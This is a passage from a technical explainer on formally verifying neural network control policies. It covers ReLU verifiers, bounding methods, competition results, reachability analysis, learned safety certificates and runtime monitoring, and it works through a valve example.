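Lechner and colleagues could guarantee that three of their laser networks would never drive towards a nearby obstacle, because they had bounds on each network's output that held for every permitted reading. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such guarantees about a network that has already been trained, by whatever method.

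Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the problem with a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy is safe on X if no input x in X has f(x) in Y. In the earlier valve example, the state x = 3.5 calls for an action of −0.4 or lower. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.1, then X is the interval from 3.4 to 3.6 and Y contains every action above −0.4. A proof has to cover the whole interval, because even if an engineer tested a million readings and found no unsafe action, a reading between two of them could still produce one.

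The same form works for a policy that chooses from a list of actions. Suppose a robot's network scores "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the highest-scoring action. When an obstacle is straight ahead, X contains every laser reading the sensor could give, allowing for noise. The policy is safe if, for every reading in X, "left" or "right" scores higher than "forward".

### Searching for a counterexample

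Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLU neurons, where ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A neuron is active and outputs a if a is at least zero; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly check whether that function reaches an unsafe value.

Take the two-neuron network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1,

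and suppose that outputs above 1.6 are unsafe. A solver looks for an x with f(x) > 1.6. The first neuron is always active, because x + 1 is at least 1. If the second is active too, the output is (x + 1) − x = 1. If it is inactive, x can only be 0, and the output is again 1. Neither case contains an output above 1.6, so the network is safe on this interval. If one of them did, the solver would return the x in question, and the engineer could run it through the network to confirm the failure.

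This search is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. The difficulty is the time it takes, because a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Bounding the output

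Another method takes less computation and finds a range that is certain to contain every output. Interval bounds do this one neuron at a time. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference, f(x), is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The true output is always 1. The interval is an over-approximation, which contains every possible output and some impossible ones. An output of 2 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x. The property would hold if the whole range were at or below 1.6 and fail if it were all above. The first pass can't determine which is true because the range contains values on both sides of 1.6.

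Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron gives [1, 1.5] and the second [0, 0.5], so the output lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same range, which is below 1.6 and so proves that the output respects the limit. With n equal pieces the range is 1 ± 1/n, so proving a limit of 1.01 would take 100 pieces. For a network with five inputs, cutting each into 100 pieces would produce ten billion boxes to check.

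*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the shared x. It replaces each neuron whose case is uncertain with two straight lines, one below the ReLU and one above it. If the neuron's input a can range from l < 0 to h > 0, then

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ h(a − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

On the interval from 0 to 1, both neurons in the example are active throughout, so no relaxation is necessary and the method finds the exact answer, 1. On the wider interval from −2 to 2, both cases are uncertain. The upper line for the first neuron is 0.75(x + 2), and the lower line for the second is αx, so

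f(x) ≤ 1.5 + (0.75 − α)x.

With α = 0, this gives a limit of 3. With α = 0.75, the x cancels and the limit falls to 1.5. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, automatically adjusts slopes like α to tighten its bounds.

The relaxation can't prove a limit of 1.2, even though the true maximum is still 1. The verifier can then prove the limit by splitting on a neuron instead of an input, which gives two cases. If the second neuron is active, f(x) is exactly 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) is at most 1.

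| Method | Bounds for x from 0 to 1 | Bounds for x from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Interval bounds | 0 to 2 | −2 to 3 |
| Interval bounds, input split in half | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 3 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation, split on the second neuron | 1 | 0 to 1 |

*Branch-and-bound* repeats this procedure. The verifier bounds the output, sets aside every part of the problem that the bounds settle, splits the rest and bounds again. Splitting on inputs suits networks with few inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting on neurons is usually the only practical choice.

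### ACAS Xu, Reluplex and the hardness proof

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear problems to networks with ReLU neurons. It avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons by deciding a neuron's state only when the search requires it. The team wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Checking one took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

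Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the problem known as 3-SAT, each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives zero exactly when all the clauses hold. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so a second output adds up ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether any input makes both sums zero is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has one.

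*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks built on this idea, each with a single hidden layer and up to 100 variables. They are meant to catch faulty verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance.

Verification can be fast on particular networks even though it is hard in the worst case, and ACAS Xu has turned out to be manageable. The competition runs the ten properties as 186 separate checks and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2026 three tools completed all 186. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, so in about a quarter of the checks the network could break the rule its engineers had written down.

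### The verification competitions

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each *instance* combines one network, one property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Of the seven tools that completed the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 instances solved (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026 against twelve others, on a main track of 3,373 instances. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the counts don't measure progress. The table shows the top four tools of 2026 and one deliberately simple entrant.

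| Tool | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs a standard adversarial search, then computes linear bounds once and stops without an answer if the bounds are inconclusive. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. This suggests that most of the effort in modern verifiers goes into proving that no counterexample exists.

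A success rate of 94 percent gives little information about any particular plant, because the rate depends on which problems people submit. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Some of those seven leave out the easy cases, so the choice didn't necessarily favour the team's tool. The rate also varies a great deal, and α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of a set of 60 image-recognition problems that another researcher picked to be difficult.

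The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network appeared in only 18 instances, some of which allow a single pixel to change. Some networks with up to 67 million parameters had just two inputs. One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but is harder to verify because more of its neurons are uncertain. Current tools can readily verify controllers with a few inputs and a few thousand parameters, at least for properties of one decision.

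Larger networks can still be harder to verify. The proposer of the 60 difficult problems trained two image classifiers to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255 and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. The wider network classified 85.4 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.5 percent for the narrower one. But the verifier could prove the answer correct for every permitted change on only 60.3 percent of images for the wider network, compared with 66.0 percent for the narrower one. It timed out on 14.3 percent of images for the wider network and 6.6 percent for the narrower one. Resolving those timeouts could reverse the ranking, so it is not known which network is more robust.

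One power-systems benchmark uses networks with 22 to 402 inputs to predict how a grid should set its generators for a given demand. The verifier checks whether small changes in demand can push the prediction too far outside the limits on power balance, line flows, generator output or voltage. The benchmark's proposers caution that the changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws, and they chose the limits so that a simple search would find no violation. The check covers one prediction, not the behaviour of a grid that follows it.

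### Wrong answers from verifiers

For a safety case, a false proof is much worse than a timeout. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when two tools disagree, they run the reported counterexample and accept the violation only if it works. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless somebody finds a counterexample, which makes the last column of the table a lower limit on the number of errors. The column counts faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 entries in that column, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

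Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox samples the network, estimates the range of its outputs from the samples and reports a property as proved if the estimate contains no violation. In 2025 it gave 55 wrong answers. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding errors, its count of wrong answers rose to 437. The same change raised CORA's count from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, although both compute bounds that are meant to be sound.

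The question of trust is more pressing for Vibecheck, which its two developers built in about two months with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes the program. It came second with no recorded error, but an operator would want better grounds than one competition result for believing its proofs. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to output its proof. A separate and much simpler program could then check the steps, so it would matter far less who or what had written the verifier.

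### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

A counterexample is a single bad input. To repair a policy, an engineer would rather know all the inputs where it goes wrong, which is the set of all x in X with f(x) in Y. Computing that set is even harder than finding one counterexample. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

Marzari and colleagues compare methods for proving a single decision safe on VCAS, a task in which an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid a collision, and on three other control tasks. The methods took longest on Dubins rejoin, a simulated formation-flying task.

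| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

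The exact method took an hour and three quarters on VCAS. PREMAP was 500 times faster because it gave up completeness. It left about a tenth of the unsafe region unmapped, but every input it reported as unsafe was unsafe. RF-ProVe, which combines bounds with random sampling, gained another factor of about 40 by also giving up soundness, which made it about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. Its map holds with high probability and may include a small share of safe inputs.

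All three approximate methods ended slightly above 90 percent on VCAS and slightly above 75 percent on two of the other tasks. They probably ran until they reached a common target, in which case the figures don't show how long the last 10 percent would take.

Whether the trade is acceptable depends on what the map is for. It hardly matters for choosing where to collect more training data, but it matters a great deal if a shield blocks the network only in the mapped states, because about a tenth of the unsafe inputs would get through. An engineer could instead map the *safe* inputs and let the network act only there. Missing a tenth of those would reduce performance somewhat, because a backup controller would take over more often than necessary. The danger would come from unsafe inputs wrongly mapped as safe. If the plant visits all of the map's inputs equally often, an error rate of 0.06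 percent is 600,000 times the one-in-a-billion baseline. PREMAP takes longer to produce a map, but it would keep the proof.

The timings come from research by Marzari's own group, which developed both of the probabilistic methods, and they cover small networks.

### From one decision to many

Marzari and colleagues classify methods by whether they give a proof or a probability, how strong the guarantee is, and whether it covers a single decision or a whole trajectory. Only three of the methods in their overview cover more than one step. They consider verification of single decisions the most mature part of the field, but warn that a policy can pass verification at every step and still lead to an accident as small errors add up.

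The policy u = −0.23x, which failed the earlier falsification test on the valve system x′ = 1.2x + u + w, shows how. It always pushes the state towards zero, and a verifier could instantly prove that u is negative for every x from 0.1 to 5 and positive for every x from −5 to −0.1. The proof would be valid, but a steady disturbance still drives the state past its limit because the push is always slightly too weak. The proved property doesn't specify how hard the valve has to push.

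Proofs of this kind also apply only inside X, which engineers often choose as a small neighbourhood around recorded states. The policy's own actions can carry the plant out of all those neighbourhoods. A policy with memory is harder to verify because its decision depends on all its inputs so far. The verifier has to consider every memory state that might arise, and it may report failures that can never happen because it has no good way to determine which of those states a real history could produce.

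A proof about one step carries over to the next if it shows that the policy, starting anywhere in a safe set, always keeps the next state inside that set. The policy in the example fails this test on the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 4, because at x = 4 it applies −0.92 and the next state can be 4.08. Such a proof requires a model of the valve and its disturbances as well as the network, and a set that the policy can stay in.

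## Can the whole control loop be proved safe over time?

To prove that a loop stays safe, an engineer has to track both the controller's decisions and the plant's responses. *Reachability analysis* takes a set of starting states, computes a set that must contain every state the loop can be in one step later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. Here the analysis takes the trained policy as fixed, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi method described earlier looks for the best possible action in each state.

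### How the error grows

The valve system is again x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.2 and a limit of |x| ≤ 5. The policy is now u = −0.7x, and the state starts between −1 and 1. Each round of the analysis bounds the actions the policy can take over the current set of states, puts those actions and the disturbances through the model, and checks whether the new set touches the unsafe region. A real plant moves continuously and could break a limit and recover before the next measurement, so the new set must also cover the states between control actions.

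The simplest analysis uses intervals. For x between −1 and 1, 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the action between −0.7 and 0.7, and the disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2, so the next state lies between −2.1 and 2.1. In later rounds the valve's limit caps the action at 1, but the computed range of the state keeps growing.

| Step | True range | Interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.7 | ±2.1 |
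| 2 | ±0.55 | ±3.72 |
| 3 | ±0.475 | ±5.66 |

The interval analysis falsely reports a possible breach of the limit at the third step. Substituting the policy into the model gives x′ = 0.5x + w, so the true range shrinks towards ±0.4. The state could reach 2.1 after one step only if the plant were at x = 1 while the policy responded to x = −1. The analysis includes this impossible case because it keeps the range of u but not the dependence of u on x. Interval bounds on a single network have the same kind of error, but in a loop the error from each step carries into the next.

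Cutting the starting range into smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem. Even if the state starts at exactly zero, the disturbance can move it anywhere within ±0.2 after one step, and the bound computed with intervals passes 5 on the sixth step.

Boxes make the bounds looser still when there are several state variables. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the analysis then draws a new upright box around the result. The box grows 1.41 times wider at each step, so after ten steps it is 32 times wider, although the true set of states stays the same size.

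### How current tools keep the dependence

The remedy is to carry a formula from step to step instead of a range. If x₀ is the unknown starting state and w₀ and w₁ are the unknown disturbances, then

x₁ = 0.5x₀ + w₀

x₂ = 0.25x₀ + 0.5w₀ + w₁.

The tool turns the formula into a range only when checking a limit. For x₂ this gives 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.55, which is exact.

A neural network is rarely exactly linear, so the tool encloses it between two lines over the current set and treats the gap as one more unknown. If a network stays within 0.05 of −0.7x, the tool writes u = −0.7x + e with |e| ≤ 0.05. The computed ranges are then ±0.75 and ±0.625, and they settle at ±0.5, slightly wider than the true ranges but far from the limit. A wide set can make the lines fit badly, which increases the bound on e and widens the next set further. Marzari and colleagues note that this conservatism grows with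 the time horizon. Splitting the starting set does reduce this kind of error, because the lines fit more closely over a small piece.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools that differ mainly in the formulas they use to represent possible states. NNV uses star sets, in which each state is a linear function of shared unknowns that obey linear constraints. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the unknowns. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with a Taylor model of the plant (a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error). JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, a simpler kind of set, for the network. The fifth tool, immrax, combines linear bounds on the network with intervals or many-sided sets.

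### Results from two years of competition

The five tools took part in the 2025 neural network control category of ARCH-COMP, the competition that also tests falsification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year, when the same tools except NNV ran the same 12 benchmarks again on the same hardware. Some benchmarks include several networks or starting conditions, so there are 23 problems in all.

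| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control decisions) | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | Proved |
| Cart with rotating weight, three networks | 4 | 5 or 20 s (10 or 20) | All proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance, eight cases | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s (10) | Three proved, five violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | Proved |
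| Double pendulum, two networks | 4 | 1 or 0.4 s (20) | One proved, one violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | Open |
| Robot navigation, two networks | 4 | 6 s (30) | Both proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | Open for the full starting set |

Between them, the tools proved 14 of the 23 properties and found violations of seven. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The quadrotor's network has three layers of 64 neurons.

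The competition marks undecided cases as "unknown" and lists no timeouts. In the docking problem, CORA finished after 95 seconds, but the set of states it computed was far too wide to prove anything, even though simulations of the same loop looked stable. The property is hard to prove because the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance. JuliaReach proved it after halving the range of starting speeds. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to analyze the network 500 times, and each analysis can add error. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range to 40 percent in each of the four variables, or 2.6 percent of the original volume.

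Tools differ greatly in how quickly they work and how much they can prove about the same network. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, which has a trillionth of the volume. An "unknown" from one tool is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unsafe.

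Training can also make a network easier to verify. The navigation benchmark includes one network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets.

Two results show how narrowly a safety proof can apply. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, and the specification requires safety for all of them. The tools simplify this by always picking either the middle acceleration or the worst-case one, which brings the aircraft closest at that moment. From an initial climb rate of −22.5, the system is safe under the middle rule but not under the worst-case rule. In the single pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the network, but immrax found a violation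 with the same network. This is because immrax models the action as changing continuously, while the benchmark holds each action for 0.05 seconds.

The four returning tools settled the same problems in both years. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum taking 14 minutes instead of 40. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues likewise found only one more verified instance in 2025 than in 2024. Sasaki and colleagues suggest harder benchmarks for future rounds, with larger networks and more complex plants. None of the 12 current benchmarks is a power grid, a water system or an industrial process. In at least half, the network learned to copy an existing controller. Reinforcement learning produced the networks for navigation and docking, and docking is still unsolved.

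### Proofs without a time limit

The quadrotor proof covers five seconds of flight and doesn't rule out a crash after that. Such a time limit is easy to remove in the valve example, because after one step the state is within ±0.7, which is inside the starting range of ±1. The same calculation therefore applies at every later step, and the state never leaves ±1. A *certificate* is a function that extends this argument to sets of any shape.

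A *barrier certificate* B proves that the loop never reaches an unsafe state. If x′ is the next state when the policy picks the action, B must satisfy

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,

B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, under every allowed disturbance.

A barrier certificate requires the network's own action to be safe, whereas the control barrier function in a safety filter requires only that some available action is safe. For the policy u = −0.7x, the function B(x) = |x| − 4 satisfies all three conditions. At x = 4 the valve is at its limit of −1, and the worst disturbance leaves the state at 4.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 4. For the weaker policy u = −0.23x, no barrier certificate exists for a start at zero, because a constant disturbance can take the state from zero past 5.

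A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the plant settles at a target state, here x = 0. It works like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still. The conditions are

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(x′) < V(x) for every other x in the region of interest.

With V(x) = |x| and no disturbance, the example meets these conditions for all |x| below 5. With disturbances of up to 0.2, V is certain to fall only while |x| is between 0.4 and 4. The proof then shows that the state approaches the band from −0.4 to 0.4 and stays there, which for most plants works as well as settling at exactly zero.

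### Training a certificate

For a nonlinear plant with several variables, nobody may know a suitable B or V, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and V together. Starting both from random parameters often fails, so the controller first learns to copy a classical linear-quadratic regulator. V then learns to fit that controller, and after that both networks train jointly. The main term of the training loss is

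max{ 0, V(x′) − V(x) + δ },

which is zero at a state where V falls by at least the margin δ.

A zero loss on sampled states doesn't prove that V falls everywhere. Suppose the policy in the example is u = −kx with k = 0.5, V(x) is |x|, the margin is 0.01 and the samples are x = 1, 2 and 3. Under the worst disturbance, the next states are 0.9, 1.6 and 2.8, so V falls each time and the loss is zero. A search between the samples finds x = 0.5, from which the state can rise to 0.55. Training on this counterexample raises k to 0.62. The search then finds x = 0.45, from which the state can rise to 0.461. Training continues, and at k = 0.7 no violations remain between 0.4 and 4.

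Ledesma Martin and Pauli run such a search every ten rounds of training, moving sampled states in directions that increase the violation. When training ends, a verifier divides the region into cells and computes an upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) over each one. If every bound is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier returns counterexamples and joint training resumes.

The verifier must also show that the state cannot jump out of the checked region while V is falling. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of V in a ring around that region, wide enough to contain any next state outside it. They certify only the states where V is below that value, because the state cannot move from there into the ring while V is falling.

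They also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, even though their plant model has no disturbance. Near the target, V barely decreases, and a numerical solver cannot reliably distinguish a tiny decrease from none. The proof can then show that the plant ends up near the target, but not that it converges to it.

Choosing the right kind of network for V removes part of the work. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use one type, called a PLNet, that satisfies

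(μ²/2) ‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2) ‖x‖²

whatever its trained parameters are, for constants μ and ν that the designer sets. V is then positive away from the target by construction, and only the decrease needs a proof. In exchange, the constants restrict the shape of the certified region. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the farthest point on its edge can be at most four times as far from the target as the nearest. The quadratic form also makes each verification problem harder to solve. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking task, both of which are small.

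Set-based training tries to remove the need for a separate verifier. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states, using over-approximations, so a loss of zero proves all three barrier conditions. Computation grows polynomially rather than exponentially. But over-approximation can keep the loss above zero even when the certificate is valid, which shifts the difficulty of proving the conditions to training.

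### What a learned certificate still leaves to prove

Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". A certificate replaces a long chain of steps with a single step, but that step has to hold over the whole region instead of a small starting set. The verifier also has to analyse more than in a check of one decision: the controller, the plant model and two copies of V, one for the present state and one for the next. If training fails to produce a valid certificate, the engineer doesn't know whether the controller is unsafe or the search was inadequate, whereas a failed trajectory shows what went wrong.

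As with Hamilton-Jacobi grids, the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables; *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that it grows exponentially for both finding and checking a certificate. Branch-and-bound avoids checking a full grid of points, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the computation still grows rapidly with the number of variables. Its method handles disturbances and was tested on six simulated systems, but the paper calls large networked systems a fundamental challenge.

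Training also gets harder as variables are added. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the states from which a controller can reach its target come to occupy a vanishing share of the surrounding box. If those states form a ball that just touches the sides of the box, they fill 79 percent of it with two variables, 8 percent with six and 0.03 percent with twelve. With many variables, random samples therefore nearly always miss these states. The paper's method uses its current estimate of the region they form to choose samples, and enlarges the training box as the estimate grows.

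The largest certified systems avoid this growth because they have special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports barrier certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The largest loop that the competition tools proved safe in 2025 or 2026 was the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. The paper's method applies to monotone systems, in which raising some variables now never lowers any variable later. It also requires that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. The verifier then needs to check only the boundary of the safe set. For example, with u = −0.7x and an upper limit on x, a check at x = 4 under the largest disturbance also covers every lower state.

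The benchmarks in that work include power-system models, so the approach may well suit parts of some grids. But the condition applies to the whole loop, including the controller, and a learned policy can break it. Under u = −2.17x, a higher state now leads to a lower state at the next step, so the shortcut fails. The 13,659-variable result therefore doesn't show that anyone can certify an arbitrary neural network controlling a system that large.

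A large number of variables can also make a test look harder than it is. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses a standard set-up where the starting states form a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, and the unsafe states lie within distance 1 of the corner (3, 3, …, 3). The gap between the two sets is about 3 with two variables and about 6 with six, so the barrier has more room as variables are added, although the computation becomes larger.

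Another option is to move part of the check to run time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* proposes a monitor that checks the certificate only around the states the plant could reach within a short horizon, and warns before its condition fails. This avoids proving anything about states the plant never visits. However, a warning is useful only if a backup controller can still act on it, and nobody knows before deployment whether a warning will come.

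### Policies with memory

All 12 competition benchmarks use feedforward networks, which base each action only on the current input. Many plants need a controller that also uses past inputs. Without a flow sensor, for example, a controller can infer a leak only from how the level has changed over time. A *recurrent* network carries information from past inputs in a hidden state h, a list of numbers that it updates after every observation o, so its action is f(h, o).

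If engineers have a model of the plant, they can treat the controller's memory h as extra state variables and run a reachability analysis on the plant and memory together. A memory of 64 numbers would increase the quadrotor's state variables from 12 to 76. Marzari and colleagues describe two other approaches. One replaces the memory with a finite set of states, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the memory. The other copies the network once for each of a fixed number of steps and checks the result as a single large network. This second approach can show that small changes in the inputs do no harm, but it doesn't cover uncertainty about the memory's initial contents.

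Proofs over time, like checks of a single decision, still lack a practical way to compute which memories can occur. Suppose a policy stores the average of its last two readings, and the plant can change by at most 0.1 per step. If the readings are accurate, the average is never more than 0.05 from the current value. A verifier without this bound may raise a false alarm by combining a reading of 0.9 with a stored average of −1. Marzari and colleagues add that even with a perfect test for which memories are possible, computing all the unsafe ones would be at least as hard as computing all of a feedforward network's unsafe inputs, which is #P-hard.

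### Several learned controllers at once

A grid or a large plant has many controllers, and each one changes what the others measure. Marzari and colleagues say a team of cooperating controllers commits a violation if at least one member, after some possible history, takes an action that breaks the shared rule. This definition lets a verifier check every controller separately and in parallel. They do not determine when separate checks are enough to ensure that the whole team is safe.

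The valve example shows why they may not be. The policy u = −1.2x cancels each deviation exactly, and by itself it is an excellent controller. If two valves on the same reactor both run it and neither reaches its limit, the loop becomes

x′ = 1.2x − 1.2x − 1.2x + w = −1.2x + w.

Each deviation is now followed by one 20 percent larger in the opposite direction. Someone who checked either policy alone would find that it always pushes in the right direction by the right amount.

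Verifying the team as one system would catch this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of controllers. Ten controllers with five possible actions each have almost ten million joint actions at every step, not counting the possible states of their memories. An engineer can instead treat the neighbours as a bounded disturbance, as in the decomposition methods for safe sets, and accept the lost performance. Where controllers compete, for example under different owners, the verifier must also consider how each might exploit the others. A method is still needed that keeps the interactions that matter without listing every combination.

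### Transformer policies

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, looks back over a whole sequence of past observations. Its *attention* mechanism gives each one a score s and takes a weighted average, in which observation i has the weight

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The verifier has to enclose attention as a curved function, because attention can't be split into active and inactive cases as a ReLU neuron can. Careless bounds ignore how the parts of that function depend on each other. For example, with two observations whose scores can each lie between −1 and 1, the true weight of the first is between 0.12 and 0.88. An interval analysis that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

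Tighter bounds would solve only part of the problem. A transformer's input also grows with each new observation, so a proof for histories of ten steps need not hold for eleven. As with recurrent networks, the verifier must also be given the set of histories the plant can produce. Marzari and colleagues' overview of tools has only one entry for transformers. It covers single decisions, and they rate it as not yet ready for reinforcement learning policies.

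## What can a safety proof leave out?

Every proof in the last two sections concerns a model of the plant, a written list of limits and an idealised version of the network. The real plant can differ from the model, and the list can omit a hazard. The computer running the network rounds its numbers, which most verifiers do not model, and someone may change the sensors, the software or the policy after verification.

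### When the plant differs from its model

The valve system x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2, has |x| ≤ 4 as its largest safe set. If the true growth factor is 1.3, a constant disturbance of 0.2 moves the state from x = 4 to 4.4, 4.92 and then 5.60, past the limit of 5, even with full corrective action u = −1. The proof that x = 4 is safe was correct for the modelled growth factor of 1.2, but with a factor of 1.3 the largest safe set is only |x| ≤ 2.67.

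A *runtime monitor* looks for such errors during operation by checking whether each new state is within the range that the model allows. At x = 4 and u = −1, the model allows a next state between 3.6 and 4.0, so a reading of 4.4 shows that something is wrong. By then it is too late to recover, because from 4.4 the real plant moves further from zero even under full braking and the most helpful disturbance.

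The monitor is more likely to detect the model error earlier on, when a backup controller still has room to act. At x = 2, the wrong growth factor adds 0.2 to the next state, so any positive disturbance takes it outside the predicted range. If every disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2 is equally likely, half of all steps at x = 2 and a quarter of those at x = 1 raise an alarm. But the monitor is only this sensitive if the disturbance bound is tight. If disturbances normally stay within ±0.1, the allowance of 0.2 hides the model error whenever |x| is below 1. A policy that keeps the state near zero could then run for years without an alarm, until an unusually large disturbance exposed the error.

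### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Engineers can also measure the model's error before they rely on it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns errors in past runs into a bound on the error in the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the basic rule. Each run gets a score, such as the largest gap in that run between a predicted state and the actual one. The engineer sorts the scores of K past runs and takes the p-th smallest as the bound C, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The score R of the next run then satisfies

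P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

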